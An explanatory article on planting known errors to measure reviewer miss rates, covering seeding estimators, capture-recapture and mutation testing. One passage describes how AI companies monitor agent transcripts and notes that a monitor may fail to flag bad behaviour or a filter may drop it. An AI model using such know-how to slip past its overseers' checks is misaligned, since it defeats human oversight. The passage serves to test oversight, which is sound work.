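# Planting known errors to measure what reviewers miss

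## What a planted error can measure

A review leaves no record of the errors it misses, so testers plant known errors to measure how well it works. A tester puts faults into the material, records where each one is, lets the reviewer work as usual, and then counts how many the reviewer reported. Software engineers call this error seeding or fault seeding and have used it since the 1970s. Airports use it to test the staff who watch X-ray screens, and researchers have tried it on doctors, referees of scientific journals and people who check the output of AI systems. The reviewer can also be a machine, such as a suite of automated tests for a program.

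### The missing denominator

The usual record of a review is a log of the errors it turned up. That is a numerator without a denominator. Suppose a reviewer reports 40 errors in one quarter and 20 in the next, over the same volume of work. The people who produce the work may have halved their mistakes, or the reviewer may have started to skim. The log looks the same either way (the figures here are invented):

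| | First quarter | Second quarter, if the work improved | Second quarter, if the checking got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors present | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Errors in the log | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors that escape | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Planted errors found, out of 20 | 16 | 16 | 8 |

Mixtures fit the log too: 40 real errors, half of them caught, also make 20.

The bottom row is what planting adds. The tester put in 20 errors each quarter and so knows the denominator for those 20. If the reviewer still finds 16 of them, the checking is about as good as before and the shorter log reflects cleaner work. If the reviewer finds 8, the shorter log is bad news. This reading assumes that the reviewer finds planted errors about as easily as real ones, which is the assumption that gives the whole method most of its trouble. It also assumes that the drop from 16 to 8 is more than luck. (It is. Someone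 who catches 80 percent on average will quite often score 14 or 18 out of 20, but almost never 8.)

People have tried to manage without the denominator. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes a common rule that compares the number of defects found with the historical average to decide whether a software document needs a second inspection. A count far above average suggests a bad document, and one far below suggests a bad inspection. But this rule sends a good document back for a pointless second inspection, and it can pass a bad document if careless inspectors find a normal number of defects. Fixed upper and lower limits may also tempt inspectors to stop once they have found a passing number.

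When few defects are reported late in a software project, the cause is more often thin testing than superb programming, McConnell (1997) argues in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*. His rule is that "no news is usually bad news", though practitioners tend to take a short defect log as a good sign. He tells of a colleague who wrote several hundred lines of code in one sitting and saw them compile without a single error. The new code turned out to be inside an instruction that told the compiler to skip it. Once he moved it, the compiler reported the usual number of errors.

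The same difficulty arises in current proposals for overseeing AI development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record defects in the research and engineering work their AI systems produce, whether a person reviewed each output, and how much AI systems helped with the review. More frequent defects would suggest that oversight is falling behind. This is reasonable as long as someone finds the defects, but a company whose reviewers grew careless would log fewer of them, at least for a while.

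Waiting can supply the denominator, the total number of errors, because some missed errors are discovered later. McConnell gives the example of an invented program with 650 defects found before release and 50 reported afterwards, for a total of 700. This total helps with the next version but comes too late for the one already on sale. It also includes only errors that cause noticeable problems. If a passenger carries a forgotten knife through a checkpoint, flies home and unpacks it, the screeners' mistake isn't counted.

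### Origins

The idea comes from counting wild animals. To estimate the size of a plaice population, the Danish fisheries biologist C. G. Johannes Petersen (1860–1928) caught some fish, marked them, put them back, and counted how many of the marked ones turned up in a later catch. If a tenth of the marked fish turn up, the later catch is probably about a tenth of all the fish. Harlan Mills applied this method to software in a 1972 IBM report, using errors inserted by the tester in place of marked fish. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a study from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, worked out the statistics of several versions, starting from the "rash assumption that basically the process works". One version, which the study credits to M. Hyman, uses no planted errors and instead treats the errors one programmer finds as the marked ones in a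 second programmer's search.

Airports adopted planted errors separately, through research on vigilance and training. The Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990 directed the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to improve the human side of airport security. One result was threat image projection, software that inserts stored images of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Fobes and McAnulty (1995), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*, set out a trial of it at Los Angeles International Airport. The FAA also evaluated it for checked baggage, on a scanner that combines computed tomography with automatic explosives detection. By June 2000 the system was about to be introduced at American checkpoints, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

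### Terms

Besides the projection itself, the Los Angeles plan included a computer exercise with images of 200 carry-on bags, 25 with a test bomb inside and 175 without.

The 25 bombs are planted errors, which means that a tester inserted them on purpose and knows where and what each one is. "Error" here means whatever the reviewer is supposed to find, even if it isn't a mistake, such as a weapon in a bag. Real errors arise in the ordinary course of the work, and nobody knows how many there are. The 175 bags without a bomb are clean items, which the tester knows contain no error. Prevalence is the share of items under review that contain an error, here 25 out of 200, or 12.5 percent. At a working checkpoint, the prevalence of real bombs is close to zero.

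Suppose a screener flags 20 of the 25 bombs and 14 of the 175 clean bags. The catch rate (the "hit rate" in the airport literature) is the share of planted errors that the reviewer reports, here 80 percent. The miss rate is the remaining 20 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that the reviewer reports as faulty, here 8 percent.

A catch rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a screener who stops every bag will catch every bomb. In Los Angeles, the projection equipment at the checkpoint recorded neither false alarms nor the total number of bags, as Fobes and McAnulty point out, so the planners could track only the share of projected threats that screeners caught there. They had to measure false alarms in the computer exercise, which included 175 clean bags. Clean items are harder to find in written work. A manuscript with ten planted errors usually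 has some of its own, so a referee who reports an eleventh may well be right.

Three more terms concern what the reviewer knows. In an announced test, such as the computer exercise with 200 images, the reviewer knows it is a test. In a blind test, the reviewer cannot tell the test item from ordinary work, but may know that tests happen. Screeners generally know that the software projects threats into some bags, and the test stays blind as long as they cannot tell which bags. A covert test is a blind test in which a person brings a real object or a prepared case through the whole process. For example, an auditor walks up to the checkpoint with a knife in his luggage, or an actor describes rehearsed symptoms to a doctor.

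### Four questions for the same test

Organisations that plant errors usually want to use the result for more than one purpose, and they do not always notice that these purposes require different things of the test. A catch rate of 80 percent may go into an estimate of the errors still in the product, a reviewer's personnel file, a statement that the checkpoint is secure, and a chart of the department's performance.

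A software team can plant errors to estimate how many real ones remain before release. If testing has found 60 percent of the planted errors, it has perhaps found 60 percent of the real ones too, and the team can calculate how many are left from the number of real errors found so far. This works only if the planted errors are representative of the real ones. McConnell advises that they cover everything the product does and every degree of severity, from faults that crash the program to cosmetic ones. Difficulty matters at least as much. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* notes that some errors are found by anyone who looks while others resist every search, and a tester in a hurry will probably plant the easy kind. The catch rate then comes out too high and the estimate of remaining errors too low, which is the more dangerous way to be wrong. It hardly matters for this purpose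 who did the reviewing, because the estimate is about the product.

Measuring how good a particular reviewer is mainly requires many planted errors per person. On a test of ten equally hard errors, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 80 percent will catch six or fewer about one time in eight, and all ten about one time in nine. A manager who compares two people on ten errors each is largely comparing their luck. With a hundred errors, the same reviewer will nearly always score between 72 and 88 percent.

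Luck affects scores more when the items differ in difficulty. In threat image projection, the software picks the object and its position in the bag at random, so one screener may get a pistol in an empty holdall and another a few wires behind a laptop. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem in terms from psychological testing. Reliability is how consistently a test ranks the same reviewers when it is repeated. The paper treats an observed score as a true score plus a measurement error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from true differences between them. Validity is how well the score reflects the catching of real errors. A test can be reliable without being valid if, for instance, it consistently rewards skill at spotting artificial-looking images.

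Ranking reviewers and estimating how many errors remain call for somewhat different planted errors. An error that every reviewer catches doesn't help distinguish better reviewers from worse ones, so a test designed to rank them has good reason to leave it out. But if a good share of real errors are that easy to catch, a representative set has to include such errors. A set of hard errors may therefore rank reviewers very well but greatly overestimate how many errors remain in the product.

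Both of those uses test only the reviewer's part of the process. To test the whole process, the planted error has to enter at the start. A projected bomb exists only on the screen, so the test begins when the image appears and ends when the screener presses a button. The screener then looks at the bag again without the bomb in it. When the suspicious object is real, a colleague still has to take the right bag, open it and find the object. A covert test includes those later steps, which projection cannot test.

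Review of AI agents' work has the same structure, with the hidden steps coming first. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the arrangement at the AI company Anthropic, based on the company's own reporting. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week. Software filters and summarises the flags, and people read about 50 transcripts. Planting a bad transcript among those 50 tests only the people reading them. To test whether the whole arrangement catches bad behaviour, the tester has to plant the transcript in the ordinary stream of agent activity, where a monitor may fail to flag it or a filter may drop it before anyone sees it. If it is missed, the tester can't tell which step failed unless someone has recorded how far it got.

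Planted errors can also show whether checking is getting worse over time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on the use of generative AI models to build, defend and test software, recommends them for this purpose when a person approves or overrides a machine's recommendations. A fall in the override rate, like a fall in logged errors, is ambiguous because the machine may have improved or the person may have stopped looking. The paper therefore compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. By its standard, an operator who never overrides a machine known to err is not reviewing at all. The paper also tracks the share of planted errors the person catches over time.

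Unrealistic errors matter less for measuring a trend than for the other uses. If reviewers catch 95 percent of the planted errors and only 60 percent of the real ones, the planted errors badly overstate the catch rate, but a fall in the first figure may still warn of a fall in the second, provided the gap between them stays roughly steady. The difficulty of the planted errors must stay constant, however, which is hard to arrange. If the tester reuses the same errors, reviewers learn to recognise them, and the catch rate rises even if reviewers are no better at finding real errors. New errors may be easier or harder than the old ones. The European airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least a tenth of its projected images every year. Projecting images into real luggage makes difficulty harder to control, because how hard a gun is to see depends on what the passenger has packed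 around it. For this reason, Fobes and McAnulty decided not to assess the difficulty of such images, and to have screeners or experts rate only those that showed a complete stored bag. They also expected supervisors to adjust the images to each screener's abilities and training needs. This is sensible for training, but a screener who improves then gets harder images, so the catch rate may stay the same.

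## Estimating how many real errors remain

The arithmetic that Mills borrowed from fisheries fits on one line. Suppose a tester plants $S$ errors. The reviewer finds $s$ of them and also finds $n$ real errors. If the reviewer catches real errors at the same rate as planted ones, then $n$ is the same share of the unknown total $N$ as $s$ is of $S$. The estimated total, written with a hat, is

$$\hat N = \frac{nS}{s}$$

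This is the seeding estimator. Subtracting the $n$ errors already found gives the number still in the product.

McConnell gives an example of an invented program in which the team plants 50 errors and tests until it believes it is almost done. By then it has found 31 planted errors and 600 real ones, so the estimated total is 50/31 × 600, or about 967 real errors, of which about 367 remain. Each planted error found represents about 19 real ones, so finding one more planted error by luck would have lowered the estimated total by about 30.

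### The model behind the formula

Statisticians picture the program as an urn. It holds $N$ white balls, the real errors, and $S$ red balls, the planted ones. A blindfolded tester draws $n+s$ balls without putting any back. The probability that exactly $s$ of them are red is

$$P(s) = \frac{\binom{S}{s}\binom{N}{n}}{\binom{N+S}{\,n+s\,}}$$

The numerator is the number of ways to pick $s$ red balls and $n$ white ones, and the denominator is the number of ways to pick $n+s$ balls of any colour. This is the hypergeometric distribution. On average, the share of red balls in the draw equals their share in the urn, so the expected number of red balls is $(n+s)S/(N+S)$. Setting that equal to the observed $s$ and solving for $N$ gives $nS/s$ again. Rounded down to a whole number, this is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of $N$ that makes the observed draw most probable.

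*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives a smaller example in which the number of real errors is known. A program has 80 real errors and 20 planted ones, and a tester finds 25 in all. If 5 of the 25 are planted, the estimate is exactly 80. If 6 are planted, it falls to 63, and if 4 are planted, it rises to 105. With 25 errors found, no estimate between these values is possible, because the number of planted errors among them must be a whole number.

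In the example, finding one planted error too few raises the estimate by 25, while finding one too many lowers it by only 17, so the formula's estimates are somewhat too high on average. The study removes nearly all of this bias by adding 1 to each of the three counts (all errors found, planted errors, and planted errors found), multiplying the first two, dividing by the third, and subtracting 1 from the result. This total includes the planted errors. For McConnell's program, the corrected estimate is 956 real errors instead of 967, a difference that hardly matters given how uncertain both figures are.

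### The margin of error

Reviewers found 31 of the 50 planted errors, or 62 percent, but their true catch rate for errors of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 74 percent, the usual 95 percent interval for such a sample. Dividing the 600 real errors they found by those two rates gives a total between roughly 800 and 1,250. McConnell's team may have 200 real errors left or 650, and would probably plan the next month differently depending on which. Chance also affected how many real errors the reviewers found, but that adds only about 50 errors of uncertainty to the total in either direction.

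Planting more errors narrows the interval, but halving its width takes four times as many. With 200 planted and 124 found, the catch rate is still 62 percent and the interval narrows to about 880 to 1,090.

The 1977 study tabulates how much the estimate can vary by chance. In one case, a program contains 270 errors, of which 60 can be treated as planted and the other 210 as real. If a tester finds 60 errors altogether, about 13 of them should be planted. In roughly nine tests out of ten, the number of planted errors found will be between 9 and 18. Finding 9 gives an estimate of 340 real errors, and finding 18 gives an estimate of 139.

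The same study explains how to choose the size of a test in advance. The tester first makes a rough guess at the total number of errors, based on the length of the program and experience with similar ones. Suppose the guess is 150, including planted errors, and the tester will accept a standard error of 30. The number planted multiplied by the number found then has to be about 2,000, so the tester might plant 45 errors and wait until the reviewer has found 45, planted or real. The estimate would still be only modestly precise, with a 95 percent interval extending about 60 errors either side, and nearly a third of the errors in the program would be planted.

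Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, derived correct confidence limits and maximum likelihood estimates for Mills's method. They covered both tests of a fixed size and sequential tests, in which the results so far determine when to stop. The two cases differ because a team that stops at a convenient moment has not drawn an ordinary random sample. Practitioners seem to have made little use of such limits. Isoda (1995), in *A criticism on the capture-and-recapture method for software reliability assurance*, criticized most of the literature for still offering a single number from the simple proportion. A manager who wants to release a program needs high confidence that fewer than some number of errors remain, and a point estimate cannot provide that confidence.

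### When every planted error turns up

The seeding estimator puts the number of remaining real errors at zero whenever the reviewer finds all the planted errors, however few the tester planted. QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II* gives the extreme case, in which finding a single planted error is enough to declare the program free of errors. Mills added a second part to his method to deal with this problem.

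The team first makes a claim, that the program contains no more than $K$ real errors. It plants $S$ errors, tests until it has found the last of them, and counts the real errors it meets on the way. If it meets more than $K$, the claim is false. If it meets $K$ or fewer, it accepts the claim with confidence

$$C = \frac{S}{S+K+1}$$

Textbooks differ in how they print this formula, so the derivation is included here. Suppose the claim is false by the narrowest possible margin, so the program has $K+1$ real errors and, with the planted ones, $S+K+1$ errors in total. If all of them are equally easy to find, each is equally likely to be found last. The team wrongly accepts the claim only if some real error is still hidden when the last planted one is found, which happens exactly when the last error of all is a real one. The chance of this is $(K+1)/(S+K+1)$, and subtracting it from 1 gives the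 formula. The team would wrongly accept the claim less often if the program had more real errors, so the formula covers the worst case.

For a fixed number of planted errors, the confidence must fall as $K$ rises, because with more real errors it is more likely that one of them comes last. Readers can use this to quickly check a printed version of the formula. With a minus sign in front of $K$, for instance, the confidence would reach 100 percent at $K = 1$ no matter how many errors the team had planted.

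To claim with 95 percent confidence that a program has no real errors, a team needs 19 planted errors, since 19/20 is 0.95. Each real error the claim allows requires 19 more, so a claim of "no more than ten" requires 209.

The 95 percent is the rate at which the procedure exposes false claims, though it is easy to misread as the probability that the program is clean. If a team applied the rule to a hundred programs that each contained exactly one real error, it would pass about five of them, even though none were clean.

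The rule also applies only if the testers find every planted error. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors on average will find all 19 in one read-through only about one time in seventy. The rule therefore suits testing that can continue until the last planted error appears, such as running a program repeatedly with new inputs, but not refereeing, where the reviewer reads a manuscript once.

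### The assumptions, and the cost of breaking them

The seeding estimator and the stopping rule work only if planted errors are as easy to find as real ones, if finding one error does not affect the chance of finding another, and if nobody adds or removes errors during the test except by fixing what testers report.

The last of these is harder than it sounds, because programmers who fix one error sometimes introduce another. Someone also has to remove the planted errors, and according to McConnell, teams commonly forget to do so or create new errors in the process. He recommends planting only errors that consist of one or two added lines of code, so that deleting those lines restores the program, and deleting them all before the final system test. He also points out that the tester has to plant the errors before the testing they are meant to evaluate. If people test by hand and cannot repeat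 their tests, errors planted halfway through will miss part of the testing, whereas automated tests can be run again.

Finding or missing one error can change the chance of finding others. A planted error that crashes the program hides any errors that would have appeared later in the run, and a reviewer who has noticed one wrong unit of measurement will start checking all the units. This mostly makes the interval too narrow and has less effect on the estimate itself. Suppose McConnell's 50 planted errors sat in ten clusters of five, and the testers found or missed each cluster as a whole. The 31 finds would then carry about as much information as ten independent trials, and the interval would widen from 800–1,250 to roughly 700–1,800.

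Unequal difficulty does the most damage, and the size of the damage is easy to work out. If the reviewer catches real errors at one rate and planted errors at another, then as the numbers grow the estimate tends to

$$N \times \frac{\text{catch rate for real errors}}{\text{catch rate for planted errors}}$$

Take a program with 100 real errors, of which the reviewer catches 40. The true number remaining is 60. What the tester concludes depends on how hard the planted errors were:

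| Catch rate for planted errors | Estimated total | Estimated remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 133 | 93 |
| 40% | 100 | 60 |
| 60% | 67 | 27 |
| 80% | 50 | 10 |
| 100% | 40 | 0 |

With planted errors twice as easy to find as real ones, the estimated total is half the true total. The estimated number of remaining errors, which the team will act on, is a sixth of the true number.

A confidence interval does not account for this. Planting ten times as many easy errors would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Even a modest gap between the detection rates for planted and real errors can matter. If McConnell's testers caught 62 percent of the planted errors and 50 percent of the real ones, the true total would be 1,200, almost at the upper end of the interval that allowed for sampling error alone.

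The stopping rule depends just as much on real errors being as easy to find as planted ones. Suppose one real error remains, and each hour of testing is half as likely to reveal it as to reveal any given planted error. With 19 planted errors, the chance that it outlasts them all rises from 5 percent to about 20 percent. If it is a fifth as likely to be revealed, that chance is about 50 percent, so a team that believes it has 95 percent confidence has only about 50 percent.

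Musa and colleagues, who wrote a standard textbook on software reliability, argued that planted errors are much easier to find because testers struggle to make errors like those that occur naturally. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2000), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, report this as the reason estimates from planted errors are inaccurate. The argument rests on experience, not a measured ratio, so it gives the likely direction of the inaccuracy but no factor for correcting it.

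The method works even though real errors differ in difficulty, as long as the planted errors match the real ones on average. Suppose half of the 100 real errors are easy and half are hard, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. The reviewer finds 45 easy errors and 5 hard ones. If the tester has planted 20 errors in the same mixture, the reviewer finds 9 easy ones and 1 hard one. Since the reviewer found half of the planted errors, the tester infers that the 50 real errors found are also half of the total, which gives the correct estimate of 100.

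### Two reviewers instead of planted errors

A second reviewer can take the place of the planted errors. Suppose two people check the same document without conferring. The first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 18 of the first reviewer's 30, or 60 percent. If the second reviewer also catches 60 percent of all errors, the 24 found imply a total of 40. Together the reviewers have found 36 different errors, so about 4 remain. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two reviewers' counts divided by the number of errors they both found.

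This version is usually called capture-recapture. It uses only real errors, so nobody has to invent convincing fakes or remember to remove them.

McConnell recommends a version for software teams in which defect reports go into two pools. His hypothetical program has 400 defects in one pool, 350 in the other and 150 in both, for an estimated total of 933. A team could assign half its testers to each pool, or put everything found on Mondays, Wednesdays and weekends into one, as long as the pools operate independently and both cover the whole product. The weekday version seems hard to run. If a programmer fixes Monday's defect that night, Tuesday's tester can't find it again, and a tester who has already seen the report may not bother to file another. Both effects shrink the overlap, which makes the estimate too high.

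Shared blind spots instead make the estimate too low, and they are probably the more common problem. Suppose the document in the first example contains 20 further errors that neither reviewer can see, perhaps because both learned the subject from the same textbook. The two lists and the estimate of 40 stay the same, but the true total is 60. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* describes the result as an estimate of only the easier errors. If the reviewers use very different techniques, they are "fishing in different waters", so their lists overlap little and the estimate is too high. When the lists have nothing in common, the formula divides by zero. The paper suggests replacing the zero with a half, but describes this choice as arbitrary.

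Hard errors cause this bias even if reviewers sometimes find them. Suppose two equally good reviewers independently read the document with the earlier mixture of 50 easy and 50 hard errors. Each finds about 50 errors, and they share about 41, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total is therefore 50 × 50 / 41, or 61. Together the reviewers have found 59, which would leave 2 errors, but 41 actually remain. Planted errors with the same mixture of easy and hard would have given the correct answer with a single reviewer, which is the main statistical argument for planting them.

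Sorting the errors by difficulty removes the bias in principle. The 1977 study includes models that do this, assuming that anyone who finds an error can tell which category it belongs to. In the example, the easy errors would give an estimate of 50. Each reviewer finds about 5 of the hard errors, and the expected overlap is half an error. In a real inspection the overlap will usually be zero, which leaves the estimate undefined, or one, which gives an estimate of 25. Most of the remaining errors are hard ones, and there is too little data to estimate their number.

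Some testers reject this kind of estimate altogether. A post on the software-testing blog DevelopSense responds to the mathematician John D. Cook, who had presented the two-reviewer formula as a simple way to estimate remaining bugs. The post objects that bugs are not a single population, because a misunderstood requirement, a slow screen and a typing mistake in the code have little in common. It compares estimating their number to counting every living thing in a fjord, rather than one species of fish. It also argues that testers don't find bugs at random, since discoveries cluster as they learn how the product works, and that one terrible bug may matter more than all the others together. Finally, it warns that testers whose bugs are counted will report more of them, but not necessarily the important ones. Cook replied that the method might still suit simpler work such as proofreading, and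 that for a program what matters is whether a user ever runs into the bug.

The objection about severity seems right and applies equally to planted errors. A count of 40 remaining errors is of limited use to someone who doesn't know whether one of them deletes the customer database. Cook's point about users also has some statistical support. Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999) note in *Estimating the Number of Faults* that testers can estimate a system's mean time to failure far more precisely than the number of faults in it. Many rare faults and a few frequent ones can produce the same failure record, so the record is a much better guide to the rate of failure than to the number of faults. The objection that bugs are too varied to count is weaker, since variety matters to the estimate only as far as it affects how easy the bugs are to find, and one can test how large that effect is.

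### Estimates checked against known totals

Briand and colleagues ran such a test on data from experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Software professionals there had inspected four requirements documents, each in two versions. Each version contained between 15 and 29 known defects. These were real mistakes, made when people wrote the documents or discovered later in development, that the experimenters had put back in. Six to eight inspectors, working separately, read each version.

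The researchers then formed every possible team from the people who had read a given document, 139 pairs in all and larger numbers of trios and foursomes, and compared each team's estimate with the known total. They tried several estimators that biologists had developed to relax the assumption that every animal is equally easy to catch. The typical (median) errors for the smallest teams were large, and all in the same direction:

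| What the estimator allows for | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No differences between defects or inspectors | 36% too low | 28% too low |
| Differences in skill between inspectors | 45% too low | 34% too low |
| Differences in difficulty between defects | 52% too low | 28% too low |

For a document with 29 defects, a typical pair of inspectors would have produced an estimate between 14 and 19. The researchers were surprised that the simplest model did best with two inspectors. Another family of estimators, developed by the statistician Anne Chao, came closer on average but was occasionally far off. In one case with three inspectors, the estimate was fifteen times the true number.

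Estimates were much more accurate with larger teams. In their earlier report on the same data, Briand and colleagues found that the best models had a median error of between 5 and 16 percent with four or more inspectors. The best models at that size allowed defects to differ in difficulty. Allowing for differences in skill between inspectors added little, but the inspectors were all experienced professionals, and a more mixed group might give a different result. The improvement with team size fits the idea that some errors are harder to find than others. With two readers, the estimator can barely distinguish a document with few errors from one with many hard ones, but with four or five, the number of errors that only one person found starts to indicate how many nobody found.

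Briand and colleagues also tried measuring how far the estimates fell short on past documents and scaling up later estimates accordingly, but this did not work for two or three inspectors. Multiplying an estimate by a constant increases its scatter, and for one of the two-inspector estimators the variance nearly quadrupled. The shortfall differed from document to document, so the corrected estimates were still too low where the underestimate had been severe and too high where it had been mild.

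Other evaluations mostly agree that the estimates are too low. In a 1995 experiment by Wohlin and colleagues, which Briand and colleagues describe, people searched a text for spelling and grammatical mistakes. The unadjusted estimates were too low, even though Cook thought the method might be practical for proofreading. But in 1998, Runeson and Wohlin found that the estimates were too high for inspections of computer code. They attributed this to the inspectors having found nearly all the defects, which left little room for an estimate to be too low.

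All these figures compare the estimates with known defects, so if the NASA documents contained mistakes that nobody noticed, the estimates fell further short than the figures show. Even simple guesses can rival these estimates. Briand and colleagues mention a study by El Emam and colleagues in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and the median error of the guesses was zero. Briand and colleagues still want an objective criterion alongside the guesses, because other people can't easily examine the basis of a guess. A reviewer who stands to gain from a good score might also guess less honestly.

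This literature contains no comparably careful test of the seeding estimator. Researchers would need material whose real errors were all known. They would then plant more errors in it and check whether reviewers found the same proportion of planted errors as of real ones. The NASA documents could have been used for this.

### When planting is worth the effort

Another method estimates how many errors remain without planted errors or a second reviewer. As a team finds and fixes errors, new ones turn up more and more slowly, and the rate of this slowdown gives an estimate of how many are left. The method works badly early in testing, because a program with many well-hidden errors and a program with fewer, more obvious ones produce nearly the same log of found errors. Planted errors can distinguish the two cases, because the tester knows how many there are and can see how fast they turn up.

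Lloyd and colleagues calculated how much planting faults improves the estimate. Suppose a program has 400 faults and testing has found 18 percent of them. By their formula, an estimate from the slowdown alone has a standard error of about 740, which makes it worthless. With 40 planted faults, the standard error falls to about 140. The formula is only approximate this early in testing, but the difference is so large that the inexactness hardly matters.

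The advantage of planting shrinks as testing goes on. Lloyd and colleagues conclude that planting brings no gain once the team has found about two thirds of the faults. Planted faults still make the estimate more precise, but testers spend effort finding them, and the same effort spent on real faults would have improved the estimate as much. This conclusion depends on real and planted faults taking the same effort to detect, which Lloyd and colleagues say may not always be a reasonable assumption. If a colleague can dismiss a planted fault in a minute while a real one takes a day to diagnose, planting stays worthwhile for longer. The conclusion also depends on all faults, planted and real, being equally easy to find. Where real faults vary a lot, an estimate from the slowdown in detections can miss the hard-to-find ones, just as an estimate from two reviewers can, and well-matched planted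 faults would have an advantage that the comparison leaves out.

Matching planted errors to real ones becomes harder at the same stage. Lee and Gupta (1988), in *Estimating Residual Fault Hitting Rates by Recapture Sampling*, point out that frequently triggered faults tend to be found early, so the faults that survive are on the whole harder to find. In the earlier example, the program has 50 easy and 50 hard errors. A first round of testing finds half of them and leaves 5 easy and 45 hard. The tester then plants 20 new errors in the original half-and-half mixture and starts a second round, which finds 10 of the 20 planted errors but only 9 of the 50 real ones. The estimate is therefore 18 real errors at the start of the round and 9 still remaining, but 41 actually remain. The same mixture of planted errors that gave a perfect estimate in the first round now gives one that misses nearly four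 fifths of the remaining errors.

This is Isoda's main criticism. He argues that the method can't be used in the final phase of testing, because it is very difficult to make enough planted bugs that are equivalent to the ones still in the program. By Mills's rule, a team that wants 95 percent confidence that no more than five errors remain has to plant 114, and each should be as hard to find as an error that has survived every test so far. Someone who knew how to write 114 such errors would have a good idea of where to look for the real ones. Isoda also concludes from a simulated application that the method overstates how many bugs a team must find before it can stop, so a careful team would test for longer than it needs to.

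His argument is strongest for software that has already been tested for a long time. It is weaker for a single review of fresh work, where the easy errors are still present and an ordinary mixture of planted ones may be a fair match. A team could also plant its errors at the beginning and leave them in through every round, so that the easy planted errors disappear along with the easy real ones and the remaining errors of both kinds are comparable. But the team would have to work for months on a program it had deliberately broken, and by the end only a handful of planted errors might be left to base the estimate on.

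## Making planted errors that resemble real ones

Musa and colleagues blamed poor estimates on planted errors that are too easy to find, but people who try to write realistic errors may also make them too hard to find. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared real faults with faults that ten people had written by hand for seven small programs, trying to make them as realistic as possible. The handwritten faults seemed harder to detect than the real ones. The comparison is indirect, because no program had both kinds and all the real faults came from a single program.

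Writing errors by hand is also slow, and whether they are realistic is a matter of opinion. Researchers have therefore looked for procedures that others can repeat, mostly for software, where a tester can run the faulty program and see what the fault does.

### Small mechanical changes to code

Mutation is the procedure that takes the least work. A tool applies fixed rules to a program line by line, and each application produces one faulty copy, called a mutant. Andrews and colleagues used four rules: change a whole-number constant, swap an operator such as "+" or "<" for another of the same class, reverse the condition of an "if" or "while" statement, or delete a statement. A program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency yielded 11,379 usable mutants, so many that the researchers ran only every tenth one.

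Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, and no general procedure can identify them all. The researchers therefore dropped every mutant that none of the available tests detected, which may also have removed some that were only very hard to detect. They then drew 5,000 random sets of 100 tests and found that the sets detected similar shares of the remaining mutants and of the program's 38 real faults.

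Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 357 real faults and 230,000 mutants in five Java programs. They found that 73 percent of the real faults were coupled to mutants, meaning that tests able to detect certain mutants also detected the real fault. Coupling another 10 percent would have required new or stronger mutation rules. The remaining 17 percent had no counterpart among the mutants. A typical example is a wrong choice of algorithm, which no one-line change imitates.

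Most real faults have a mutant that behaves like them, but the reverse doesn't hold. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults and found that only about 10 percent of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. Some of the rest may resemble real faults outside the sample. Mutants are still useful for comparing two test suites, because Just and colleagues found that suites that detect more mutants also tend to detect more real faults. But the seeding estimator needs a representative sample of errors, and mutants drawn at random are probably not representative.

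Mutants seem to differ from real faults in both type and location. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that the standard rules for generating mutants may produce too many simple arithmetic and logic bugs and too few defects in algorithms and data structures. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) says that mutants may also be spread more evenly across a program than real faults are. It also mentions a study by Patterson and colleagues, which concluded that mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults.

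### Historical bugs put back

A tester can reuse real errors instead of inventing new ones. Version-control systems keep every past state of a program, so the tester can find a change that fixed a bug and undo it in the current code.

The hard part is finding usable cases. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. Both versions compiled in 836 cases, and a test could reproduce the bug in 437. Developers often mix a repair with new features, so the researchers then separated the two by hand, with two people checking each case and a third settling disagreements. That left 357 bugs, or 30 percent of the original set. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites an attempt to reproduce machine-learning bugs from curated collections, which succeeded for only 52 percent of them. Security researchers once needed about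 six months to assemble fourteen well-documented bugs.

These errors are real but not a random sample of real errors. Somebody found each one, fixed it, and in this procedure also wrote a test for it, so the bugs that are hardest to find are missing. Reviewers who have worked on the program for years may remember the old bugs. If the code is public, an AI reviewer may have been trained on both the bug and its fix.

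### Bugs inserted along a program's path

*LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool that inserts security bugs automatically. The tool first runs the program on an ordinary input file and tracks where each byte goes. It picks four bytes that the program reads but hardly uses to decide what to do next, and a later point in the run where the program handles memory. It adds code there that shifts a memory address if the four bytes hold one particular value out of about four billion, so ordinary files almost never trigger the bug. The tool then builds a file with that value and keeps the bug only if the file crashes the program.

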